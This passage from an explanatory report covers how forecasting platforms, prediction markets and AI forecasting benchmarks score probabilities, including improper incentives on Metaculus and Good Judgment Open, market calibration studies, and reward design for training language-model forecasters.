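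Lee and colleagues could study rare events without this difficulty, because their replays supplied the probabilities. From the simulated cities they selected 940 questions whose true probability was above zero but no more than 5%, regardless of what happened in any single replay. The events had an average probability of 1.5%, and all 24 AI models overestimated it, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. Selecting questions this way also means that a forecaster who said 5% every time would have beaten every model, but only by knowing that no event in the set was more likely than that.

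## How forecasting platforms collect and score probabilities

Weather services can tell their employees what to forecast and when, but public forecasting platforms depend largely on unpaid volunteers, who pick their own questions, update their forecasts when they like and compete on a leaderboard. The platforms score forecasts with the Brier score or the log score, then combine each person's scores over time and across questions. Combining proper scores carelessly can reward people for reporting probabilities they don't believe. In prediction markets, traders win or lose money instead of receiving scores, and the public reads the market price as a probability.

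### Metaculus

On Metaculus, a forecaster answers a yes-or-no question with a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. On a multiple-choice question they divide 100% among the options, and for a quantity or a date they enter a probability distribution over the possible values. The public sees the Community Prediction, a median of everyone's forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones.

Both of the site's main scores are versions of the log score. The *Baseline score* compares a forecast with one that gives every outcome the same probability. On a yes-or-no question, if *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, the score is

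$$100\,(1 + \log_2 q)$$

A forecast of 50% therefore earns 0, and certainty would earn 100 if it were allowed. The worst possible score is −897, for giving 0.1% to something that happened. Metaculus illustrates the incentives with a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance:

| | Says 70% | Says 80% | Says 90% | Says 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the event happens | +48 | +68 | +85 | +99 |
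| Score if it doesn't | −74 | −132 | −232 | −564 |
| Expected score | +24 | +28 | +21 | −34 |

When events have an 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 99% scores better than a forecast of 80% four times out of five, but it loses more in the fifth case than it gains in the other four. Someone who looked at a single question would usually conclude that the boldest forecaster was the best.

The *Peer score* compares forecasters with one another. It is the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. Suppose three people give an event 80%, 60% and 50%, and it happens. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.69, so their Peer scores are +38, −5 and −33. The Peer scores on any question add up to zero, so a hard question doesn't lower everyone's score.

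Metaculus limits probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the log score finite. This makes the site less useful for very unlikely events, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to enter one in a thousand. For questions about quantities, Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to every predictive distribution, so that no value in the question's range has a density of zero.

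Forecasters can update as often as they like, and Metaculus averages their scores over the whole time a question is open. In its example, a question lasts five days and resolves "yes". A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, says 40% on the second and 70% on the third, keeps that forecast on the fourth, and says 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. Days without a forecast count as zero, so anyone who expects a positive score gains by starting early.

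### Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment Open, the second platform, grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, forecasters divide 100% among the possible answers, and the site adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the result (1 for the correct answer, 0 for the others), on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.18, and a forecast of 60% for the correct answer and 10% and 30% for two others scores 0.26.

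The site calculates a score for each day and carries a forecast forward until its author replaces it. Nobody can withdraw a forecast, because people would delete the ones that were going badly. The public sees a graph of the consensus, which is the average of the most recent 40% of current forecasts.

The site ranks forecasters on its leaderboard by *Relative Brier Score*. For each question, it takes the forecaster's average daily Brier score, subtracts the average of the crowd's median daily score, and multiplies the difference by the forecaster's participation rate. The participation rate is the share of possible days on which the forecaster had an active forecast. Suppose someone averages 0.20 while the median averages 0.30, and has an active forecast on 60 of 100 days. Their Relative Brier Score is (0.20 − 0.30) × 0.6 = −0.06, and a negative score means they did better than the median.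 The site adds these scores across questions, counting skipped questions as zero.

Multiplying a forecaster's average score by their participation rate discourages waiting. Otherwise, a forecaster could join a question late, when the answer was nearly obvious, and get an excellent average score. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual foresight* that most research on forecasting tournaments has this flaw, because it averages Brier scores only from each person's first forecast onwards. Some studies fill in the missing days with the group's average forecast, but waiting can still improve a forecaster's score, since the group's forecasts also improve as news arrives.

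Schuler and colleagues propose giving later days more weight, arguing that a mistake made when the answer is easy to see reflects worse on the forecaster than an early one. They tested several such scores on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year tournament. They prefer weights that rise linearly, partly because this version gave "superforecasters" better scores than the other rules. That is a weak argument because earlier researchers had picked the superforecasters for their ordinary Brier scores. The weighting also suits people judging forecasters' skill better than people using the forecasts, who may need to act while the answer is still hard to see.

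### Credit for near misses

Some questions have answers in a natural order, such as ranges for the price of oil. Suppose the price ends between $70 and $80. One forecaster gave 10% to a price below $60, 60% to $60–70 and 30% to $70–80. Another gave 60% to a price below $60, 10% to $60–70 and 30% to $70–80. Both forecasts score 0.86 on the 0 to 2 scale, although the first put much more probability close to the correct range.

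Good Judgment Open uses a special "ordered categorical scoring rule" for these questions. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, give the usual formula for an ordered Brier score. With *M* answers in order,

$$\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M-1}(F_m - D_m)^2$$

where *F*<sub>m</sub> is the total probability given to the first *m* answers and *D*<sub>m</sub> is 1 if the correct answer is among them and 0 otherwise. This is the ranked score from the Brazil match, averaged over the yes-or-no questions, which here are whether the price will be below $60, below $70 and below $80. The first forecaster gave these events 10%, 70% and 100% and scores 0.17. The second gave them 60%, 70% and 100% and scores 0.28.

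In its flu-forecasting challenge, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention added up the probabilities that a forecaster had given to every value within a set distance of the outcome, then took the logarithm of the total. This rewarded near misses, but Johannes Bracher showed in 2019 that the score is improper.

Accepting near misses when scoring a forecast can reward overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster believes that the flu season will peak in week 5 with a probability of 25%, in week 6 with 50% and in week 7 with 25%. The score is the natural logarithm of the total probability that the forecast gave to weeks within one week of the actual peak. If the forecaster reports these probabilities, the score is ln 1 = 0 for a peak in week 6 and ln 0.75 = −0.29 for a peak in week 5 or week 7, so the expected score is −0.14. Putting 100% on week 6 instead would earn 0, the best possible score,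 in all three cases.

The ordered Brier score also gives credit for being close, but the same exaggeration worsens the forecaster's expected score. Putting 100% on week 6 has an expected score of 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the honest forecast, and lower is better.

### Questions that can end early

Many questions are about whether something will happen before a deadline, such as whether a prime minister will leave office this year. These questions close as soon as the event happens, and otherwise stay open until the deadline. A score averaged over the days a question was open therefore gives each early day more weight when the answer is "yes".

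Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that this makes Good Judgment Open's rule improper. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after exactly two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question closes after a year with the answer "no". A forecaster says *q* for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0% for the rest of the year. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life and the first forecast counts in full. Otherwise it counts for only two weeks out of 52. On the 0 to 1 scale, the expected score is

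$$0.1\,(1-q)^2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{52}\,q^2$$

The expected score is lowest when *q* is 74%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% expects a score of 0.081 from reporting it honestly and 0.026 from reporting 74%. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, because the forecaster can't change that score.

The exaggeration grows as the early period gets shorter. If the chance is *t* and the first forecast would cover a share *w* of the full period, the best report is

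$$\frac{t}{t + (1-t)\,w}$$

For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, this gives 88%. Sempere and Lawsen say 99.86% because they entered 1 instead of 0.01 for the chance.

Good Judgment Open last updated its scoring rules in June 2024. They still multiply scores by the participation rate and list no reduction for questions that end early, so the flaw probably remains. Good Judgment Inc, the company behind the site, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the problem and had raised it with the sponsors of the original intelligence tournament, but that other participants had voted against a correction. That tournament averaged each question's daily scores and then averaged the questions, so a day in a short question counted for more than a day in a long one. The company's in-house platform for its superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule.

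Nobody has measured how much this incentive distorts real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. The consensus probability started too high, as one would expect from the incentive. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that forecasters exaggerated deliberately, and think people may have picked up the habit from their scores. A single question is weak evidence, since forecasters can overestimate the chance of a political upheaval for many other reasons.

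The flaw may also partly explain a well-known finding about combining forecasts. The Good Judgment Project improved its scores by moving its crowd's average towards 0% or 100%, for instance from 70% to 85%. Sempere and Lawsen show that the improper rule can reward such a shift even when the original number was right. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question and can't happen after that. Forecasting 60% for the first half has an expected score of 0.168, while forecasting 75% has a better one of 0.150. They guess, however, that the rule's effect on the project's results was small.

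To fix the rule, a platform can divide by the question's scheduled length instead of its actual length. In the example with the 10% chance, the first forecast then counts for two weeks out of 52 whether or not the event happens, and the expected score becomes

$$\tfrac{2}{52}\left[0.1\,(1-q)^2 + 0.9\,q^2\right]$$

which is lowest at 10%. Metaculus does this by counting every day between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as zero. It calls the practice "score truncation" and compares it to treating each day as a separate question with a weight fixed in advance. Users often find the result strange. A forecast of 74% earns a Baseline score of +57 if the event happens, but if it stood for only two weeks of a year-long question, it adds about +2.

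Good Judgment Open has a similar problem with its *challenges*, groups of questions that share a leaderboard. Some questions are due to end after the challenge does. If such a question resolves before the challenge ends, "usually, because the event occurred", the site scores it. If not, the question moves to a later challenge. Of these questions, the first leaderboard therefore counts mostly those where the event occurred, which is the forecaster's dilemma again, and it favours people who gave high probabilities. The later challenge eventually counts the rest, but forecasters have a reason to worry about them only if they care about that leaderboard.

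Some forecasters take into account how long they will wait for a score. On the platform CSET-Foretell, a member of the top 1% commented on a four-year question about antitrust lawsuits that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" could come only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his forecasts there. Platforms can also close, as CSET-Foretell's successor did under RAND. Its archive lists 409 published questions, of which 298 received scores.

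### Choosing questions and copying the crowd

When a platform ranks people by their average Brier score, forecasters do best by answering only easy questions. Suppose someone has an average of 0.09. Even if they know that an event has exactly a 30% chance, their expected score for forecasting it is 0.21, so answering would on average make their ranking score worse. Sempere and Lawsen show that this forecaster should skip all events with a chance between 10% and 90%. Any forecast between 30% and 70% will worsen their average whatever happens, because even the better outcome gives a score above 0.09.

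Subtracting the crowd's score removes most of the advantage of easy questions, but averaging these relative scores gives forecasters a new reason to skip questions. Suppose the crowd gives an event 5% and a forecaster knows it won't happen. A forecast of 0% beats the crowd by only 0.005 on the 0 to 2 scale. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters typically lead by more than 0.05, so this correct and useful forecast would lower their average lead. Good Judgment Open avoids this by adding up relative scores instead of averaging them, so a small lead still helps a little.

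Adding up scores rewards people for answering as many questions as possible, and the easiest way to do that is to copy the crowd. If three people forecast 80%, 60% and 50%, their average forecast is about 63%. If the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.150, while someone who copies the average forecast scores 0.134. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.417 and the copier scores 0.401. Either way, the copier's score is lower, and so better, by 0.016, even if the copier knows nothing about the question. This follows from the curved shape of the Brier score, and the log score has the same property.

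Sempere and Lawsen conclude that a forecaster with a relative Brier score should always copy the crowd's forecast instead of leaving a question blank. Their proof compares the copier's score with the average of the other forecasters' scores, but Good Judgment Open uses the median. On a yes-or-no question, the median score is the score of the median forecast, so copying that forecast gives a relative score of zero. Metaculus's Peer score uses an average, so the Community Prediction has a positive Peer score.

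Copying was a bigger issue under Metaculus's old points system, which the site replaced in late 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a dispute over that system. On many questions forecasters gained points even when completely wrong, so someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would beat someone who spent an hour on one. The rule was proper, since an honest probability still had the highest expected score on each question, but critics objected that it gave people no reason to think before answering. Anthony Aguirre, the site's founder, replied that Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more forecasts. A lazy participant who wants points should repeat the crowd's forecast, which leaves it unchanged. But a thousand copies of one number make the crowd look more confident than it is, and Sempere and Lawsen add that copiers rarely update, which slows the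 crowd's response to news. Lawsen, who was then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought copying the median on every question could take a new user into the top 100 within months.

Metaculus's new scoring system has one leaderboard for total Baseline scores, which rewards volume, and another for average Peer scores, which rewards people who research a few questions deeply. When a user objected that the system would still reward copying the Community Prediction, Metaculus agreed that copying would produce a high Baseline total. To make copying harder, the site hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions. Metaculus can also calculate a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast standing when the Community Prediction appears, so forecasters can't earn a good one by copying the crowd.

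Competing against the crowd also gives forecasters a reason to keep what they know to themselves. Eight of Metaculus's top ten forecasters in 2021 commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. A tournament with $50,000 in prizes received so few comments in its first round that the organisers required three from each person. A dishonest forecaster could also create fake accounts that make terrible forecasts, which would improve the relative score of anyone answering the same questions. Sempere and Lawsen suggest scoring people partly on the whole group's forecast, so that they benefit from sharing information. But the rewards would have to depend directly on the scores, so the organisers couldn't fix the size of the prize fund in advance.

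### Prizes for the top places

Finishing in the top three of a forecasting contest takes an unusually good score, which accurate probabilities tend not to produce. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing with 30 others on five questions about quantities. When the forecaster reported the true distributions, it finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, compared with about 10% by pure chance. When it distorted its forecasts on two questions, it did so 17.3% of the time.

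In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, some skilled forecasters took the question closest to 50% and moved their answer to 0% or 100% at random. They reached the top five more often than any other group. Honest forecasters of the same skill reached it least often, even less than unskilled ones. On a question with a 50% chance, an honest forecast always scores 0.25, while a random guess of 0% or 100% scores either 0 or 1. The guess has a worse expected score but gives the forecaster a chance to score better than everyone who was honest.

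Titles, like money, can encourage forecasters to gamble. Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the top 2% of people on its public site, so a volunteer who wants the title has a reason to take risks with their forecasts. MacKay advises against any winner-takes-all prize, and his caution at the end of the York football contest seems to support that advice.

The number of questions matters most in reducing the incentive to distort forecasts. In the simulations, forecasters gained from distortion when there were five questions, but with about ten, the gain from distorting any single question was much smaller. A platform can also hold a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. If the chance of winning rises in proportion to a proper score, forecasters still do best by reporting the probabilities they believe, though Sempere and Lawsen note that a prize that barely depends on skill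 would give people little reason to work hard.

Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided its tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, with nothing for negative totals. Squaring rewards people who answer many questions and start early, but it also rewards risk. A forecaster certain to total 100 has a square of 10,000, while one equally likely to total 0 or 200 has an average square of 20,000 and so can expect roughly twice the prize. With more independent questions, a skilled forecaster's expected total grows faster than its random variation, so gambling helps less. Metaculus therefore calls the method "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

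### How a price becomes a probability

On Kalshi and Polymarket, a trader enters an order for a number of contracts at a stated price. Each contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, and the public sees the price at which people trade. If a contract costs 62 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 70% chance, the trader expects an average profit of 8 cents from buying it. Such purchases push the price up, and sales by people who think 62 cents is too much push it down. The price therefore reflects the beliefs of people with money at stake, and people who agree with the price have no reason to trade.

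A prediction market's price need not equal its traders' average belief. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) cites a 2006 proof of this by the economist Charles Manski. For example, suppose ten traders each stake $100. Six of them think an event has a 65% chance, and four think it has a 10% chance. At a price of 60 cents, the first six spend $600 on 1,000 "yes" contracts, and the other four spend $400 on 1,000 "no" contracts at 40 cents each. The two sides match, so the price settles at 60 cents, even though the average belief is 43%.

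Fees can also affect prices. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* starts from a model in which the price equals the true probability. Equal trading fees on both sides preserve that equality, but fees on winnings generally don't. Even equal fees hurt buyers of cheap contracts more. If a contract costs 5 cents and the event has a 5% chance, a one-cent fee means an average loss of 17% of the money paid. On a 95-cent contract with a 95% chance, the same fee means an average loss of about 1%.

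For distant events, traders must also consider what else they could do with the money. If a savings account pays 4%, a contract that is certain to pay a dollar in a year is worth only about 96 cents, so a price of 96 cents can mean that traders are nearly certain. Over a century the problem becomes severe, because a trader who doubles their money by being right would have done far better in the stock market. One proposed remedy is to invest the stakes in an index fund until the question resolves. According to Astral Codex Ten, even this probably would not give traders enough reason to correct small pricing errors on such distant events.

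A price also depends on the contract's exact terms. On an old market called the Foresight Exchange, the price once implied a 20% chance that the US government would collapse by 2025. Astral Codex Ten suspected the price was that high because the rules counted a gold price of $2,500 an ounce as a sign of collapse. False information can also move a price. In 2017 an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Debbie Stabenow, a US senator from Michigan. On the market PredictIt, the contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70.

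### How well market prices match frequencies

Le tested the calibration of market prices with 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025, fitting the equation

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the price and *P* is how often the event happened. If *a* is close to zero, a value of *b* above 1 means that prices stay too close to 50%, and a value below 1 means that they are too extreme. Le estimated *b* separately for different subjects and times before resolution. Putting some of the Kalshi estimates into the equation, with *a* set to zero, shows what a 70-cent price would mean in each case:

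| Subject | Last hour | 12 to 24 hours before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 81% |
| Sport | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| Weather | 64% | 68% | 76% |

In the final day, cryptocurrency and sports prices are close to the observed frequencies, so a reader can take them more or less at face value. Political prices are too close to 50% at almost every stage, and the same pattern appears on Polymarket. Le estimates that a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution has about an 83% chance of paying out. On Kalshi, the prices of large political trades were even closer to 50% than those of small ones, although large trades might be expected to come from better-informed people. Le found no dependable sign of this on Polymarket. By a cautious estimate, about half of the variation in *b* was statistical noise,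 so the individual cells of the table are less certain than the general pattern.

Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where much of the other research has concentrated. Gamblers have long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern that economists call the favourite–longshot bias. In *Makers and Takers* (2026), Bürgi, Deng and Whelan studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices were informative and became more accurate as markets approached closing. But cheap contracts paid out far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees, while expensive ones earned small profits. However, *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites studies of betting on baseball and ice hockey that found the opposite bias.

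The size of the bias, and even its direction, can depend on how researchers count. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts, made between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what buyers would have earned by holding each contract until it resolved:

| Method of averaging | Contracts below 10 cents | Contracts at 90 cents or more |
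|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | Positive |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Suppose one event lists 20 contracts at 5 cents, all of which lose, and another lists a single 5-cent contract that pays a dollar. The 20 losers return −100% each and the winner returns +1,900%, so the average over all 21 contracts is about −5%. Averaging within each event first, then across the two events, gives +900%. On Polymarket, longshots tended to have worse returns in events with many contracts. The loss of 19.3% is also uncertain, because its margin of error includes zero.

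These losses come from small errors in probability. If buyers lose 6.3% on average on contracts that cost 8 cents, the events happen about 7.5% of the time, compared with the 8% implied by the price. That difference matters little to someone who wants to know whether an event is likely, but it adds up for a trader who buys thousands of such contracts.

The bias in extreme prices also depends on how much time is left before resolution. In *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) studied contracts on the day's highest temperature. Long before the outcome, traders mainly overpaid for unlikely temperatures. In the last 1 to 12 hours they overpaid for the favourites, and by nearly ten times as much. This fits Le's finding that weather prices are too extreme shortly before resolution. When Qiu and Qiu used the pattern to correct the prices, the scores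 showed no statistically significant improvement, so finding a bias in past prices doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

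## How tests of AI forecasters handle single answers and probabilities

Forecasting is an attractive test for language models because nobody can leak the answer to a question about next month. Some researchers ask each model for probabilities and score them with the Brier score. Others ask for one answer and count how often it is right, although this doesn't distinguish a careful forecaster from a reckless one.

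### Tests that score probabilities

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that automatically collects new questions every night from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other five are datasets, such as a record of protests and armed conflicts. Templates turn the data into questions, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by 10%. Every two weeks the organisers release 1,000 questions, and AI developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts.

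Half of these questions combine two events, and a model has to give a probability for each of the four ways they could turn out. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that American share prices will reach a record high and a 30% chance of a recession. The chance of both would be 12% if the two were unrelated, but it might be 3% if recessions usually hold share prices down. In either case the most likely answer to "Will both happen?" is "no", so only a probability can show whether the model has taken the connection into account.

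Questions from markets and platforms can stay open for a long time. Until a question resolves, Karger and colleagues score each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day. Forecasters do best on this interim score by reporting what they expect the crowd to forecast later. That equals their own probability if they trust the crowd to respond sensibly to news, but if they expect the crowd to stay wrong, they have a reason to move their forecast towards the crowd's. When the question resolves, the ordinary Brier score replaces the interim one.

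Yang and colleagues, who built Prophet Arena, describe ForecastBench inconsistently. Their table of rival tests marks it as probabilistic, but when they argue against accuracy, they list it among studies that "ask LLMs to predict a deterministic outcome". The table is correct. According to ForecastBench's own paper, forecasters submit a number between 0 and 1, which is scored with the Brier score. Karger and colleagues chose that score partly because it is strictly proper.

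Prophet Arena also asks for probabilities. Its organisers give every model the same news summaries and latest market prices, so that scores don't differ because some models search better than others. Yang and colleagues justify probabilities by the randomness of events, but Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, give a reason that doesn't depend on randomness. Anyone who weighs a probability against costs needs the number itself to be right, so they report calibration as well as the Brier score in their own test, FABench.

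### Tests that score single answers

The best-known test of single answers is FutureX (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, *FutureX*, 2025), a continuously updated test for AI agents, meaning models that can search the web and use other tools. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes its four levels. The easiest has single-choice questions with a few options, and the second has questions with several correct answers. The third has open-ended questions about matters that change slowly, and the fourth has open-ended questions about matters that change quickly. The levels count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a model's score, so open-ended questions make up 70% of it.

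Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diverse by Reasoning* that the scoring varies by level. Single-choice answers are either right or wrong. On the open-ended levels, where the answer is an ordered list, a perfect list scores 1, and any other list scores 0.8 times the share of correct items it contains. A list with four of the five right names scores 0.64. The model does not report its confidence at any level, so a lucky guess scores as much as a well-founded answer.

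*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to give probabilities for yes-or-no questions, because a probability lets a model express uncertainty and provides more detailed feedback. Its daily benchmark instead uses single answers in four formats, including multiple choice and numbers, to test whether skill learned on yes-or-no questions carries over to other kinds.

For questions with a list of options, they use the F1 score, which allows for several correct answers:

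$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct options named}}{\text{options named} + \text{options that were correct}}$$

One of their sample questions asks for the result of a football match between Shimizu S-Pulse and V-Varen Nagasaki. Suppose a forecaster gives a home win 48%, a draw 30% and an away win 22%. Naming only the home win has an expected score of 0.48. Naming the home win and the draw scores 2/3 if either happens, for an expected score of 0.52, and naming all three always scores 0.50. The best reply is therefore "home win or draw", although only one of them can happen. Han and colleagues prevent this on two-option questions by giving zero to anyone who names both, but their rules include no such penalty for questions with more options.

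The benchmark also has few questions, with at most five yes-or-no questions a day, which count for a quarter of the total score. Over the four days on which Han and colleagues compared leading models, one more correct yes-or-no answer would have added at least 1.25 points to a model's total. Qwen3-Max-Thinking came first with 39.0 points, only 2.0 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 in third place.

Chetlapalli and colleagues tested whether a few models chosen for their different ways of reasoning could forecast better by voting than all 25 models in their study. Half of their 200 questions came from Bench to the Future, a test in which models give the probability of a yes-or-no event. They replaced each probability with a single answer, counting 50% or more as "yes", and took a majority vote. They kept the voting rules simple so that any improvement would come from the choice of models. One group of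 three models was right on 83 of these 100 questions, against 80 for all 25 together.

Converting each model's probability to "yes" or "no" before a vote hides how confident the model was and can change the group's answer. If three models give probabilities of 55%, 55% and 5%, the vote is two to one for "yes", but their average is 38%, which favors "no". The results therefore can't show whether the smaller group's probabilities were any better, and its lead comes from three questions.

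### Questions whose outcomes nobody can list

Asking for a single answer makes more sense when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, give the example of which company the US government would buy a stake of more than 5% in by September 2025. Supplying a list of companies would make the question much easier, since the hard part is thinking of the right one. They also object to training on yes-or-no questions, because a model with wrong reasoning still has about a 50% chance of answering correctly, and when it does, training reinforces the bad reasoning.

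Their solution is to ask the model for its best answer and for the probability *q* that this answer is right. The score is

$$S = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Subtracting 1 from both lines gives another common version, −(1 − *q*)² if right and −1 − *q*² if wrong, with the same incentives. If the forecaster believes that the chosen answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score is

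$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the forecaster should state the probability they believe. Their expected score is then *p*², which is highest for the answer they think most likely, so the rule also rewards naming that answer.

Chandak and colleagues asked in one question who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The answer was Yulia Svyrydenko. Suppose a forecaster had given her a 60% chance and another candidate 30%. The forecaster's expected score would be 0.36 for naming Svyrydenko with 60%, 0.27 for naming her but overstating the probability as 90%, and 0.09 for naming the other candidate with 30%.

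The score depends only on the most likely answer. A forecaster who gives the other 40% to one rival gets the same score as one who spreads it over twenty, although the difference would matter to a foreign ministry preparing for the new government. Forecasters could also gain by being vague, since "a member of the present government" is more likely to be right than any one name. Chandak and colleagues prevent this by requiring answers in a set form, here a full name. Another language model then judges whether the answer matches the outcome. In manual checks, these judgments were right at least 95% of the time.

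*FutureSim*, a test that replays world events from January to March 2026, reports both accuracy and calibration. The best agent was right 25% of the time, and many agents were worse calibrated than a forecaster who always gives the same probability. The accuracy is hard to interpret because nobody knows how predictable the events were. The poor calibration is easier to criticise, because an agent that is right a quarter of the time could give its answers probabilities of about 25%.

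### Training models on what happened

Developers use scores to train forecasters as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. For a maths problem, the program can compare each answer with the correct one. For a forecast, it would ideally compare each answer with the event's probability, but usually the only information available is whether the event happened.

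Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, uses a die to explain the difficulty. The right probability of a six is 1/6, but after a six is rolled, a forecast of 100% earns the highest reward. A proper scoring rule corrects this only over many rolls. Suppose the model forecasts 25%. As the forecast increases, the reward rises at a rate of 1.5 if the die lands on six and falls at a rate of 0.5 if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these rates average about −0.17, which correctly pushes the forecast down. But the push from any single roll is at least three times as strong as the average, and one roll in six pushes the forecast in the wrong direction.

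To measure the effect of this noise, Levy trained a small model on school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, the program rewarded the model for getting close to the true answer. In another, it treated the answer as a probability and drew an outcome, so a problem with the answer 60 had a "correct" result of 100 in 60% of draws and 0 in the rest. In a third, it rewarded the model only for using the right format. After 512 problems, the model gave the true answer about 75% of the time in the first version, about 65% in the second and about 67.5% in the third. On average, training on simulated outcomes was slightly worse than giving no useful feedback, though the results varied with the random draws.

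Part of the problem was probably the training method, GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Because of that division, even a proper scoring rule can reward overconfidence. On events with a 60% chance, Frank's forecast of 70% beat Alice's 60% more often, but Alice had the better average Brier score because she won by larger margins. Dividing by the standard deviation makes all the margins the same size. The 70% forecast wins 60% of the time, so training pushes the model towards it, and by the same logic towards 80% and beyond.

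In a note added in October 2026, Levy cites work by Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec showing that removing the division improves calibration. Levy had left it in and now thinks this weakens the results on training with outcomes. In the maths experiment, the division would have pushed answers away from the true number and towards 0 or 100. It doesn't explain why models trained on real resolved questions ended up giving 50% every time, which Levy attributes to noise.

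Levy instead used prices from 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions as the target probabilities. The reward was the expected log score a forecast would earn if the market price were the true probability. Training raised the smallest model's average score from −1.66 to −0.42, where higher is better, while the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62 with the same short news summaries. With longer summaries, Claude's score improved much more than the small models' did. Because the measure rewards agreement with the market, a model that reproduced every price would get the best possible score but have no advantage over someone who looked up the price.

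Training on outcomes can work on a larger scale. Han and colleagues gave three small models 500 yes-or-no questions a day for eight days. Each evening they looked up the answers to the previous day's questions and used the Brier score as the reward. On average, they discarded about 36% of the questions because they couldn't find the outcomes in time. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved on a separate set of 500 questions.

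Chandak and colleagues also trained on outcomes, without the division that Levy regrets, and compared different rewards. Rewarding accuracy alone made calibration worse, as one would expect when the stated probability has no effect on the reward. Rewarding only the score for the answer and its probability made the model explore less on hard questions. The formula shows why. If the model states a probability of 5%, switching from an answer with a 5% chance to one with a 10% chance adds only 0.005 to its expected reward, compared with 0.05 under accuracy. They therefore combined the two. If the program simply adds them, the expected reward is

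$$p + p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

which is still highest for the likeliest answer with its true probability. Their 8-billion-parameter model became competitive with much larger commercial models on questions from May to August 2025.

Because outcomes arrive slowly and are noisy, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead has another language model grade how the forecaster searches, weighs evidence and justifies its probabilities, without seeing what happened. In support, the paper reports that among 150 forecasts on 30 Polymarket questions, those with faulty reasoning picked the right outcome about as often as the rest. This is weak evidence that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning, because the sample covers only 30 questions and counting right answers would miss an error that turned a 60% forecast into 90%. The trained models' Brier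 scores are better support for the method.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

In ForecastBench's first comparison, in 2024, Karger and colleagues put 200 questions to models, members of the public and superforecasters. The best models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did only about as well as the median forecast of people with little or no forecasting experience, and clearly worse than the superforecasters.

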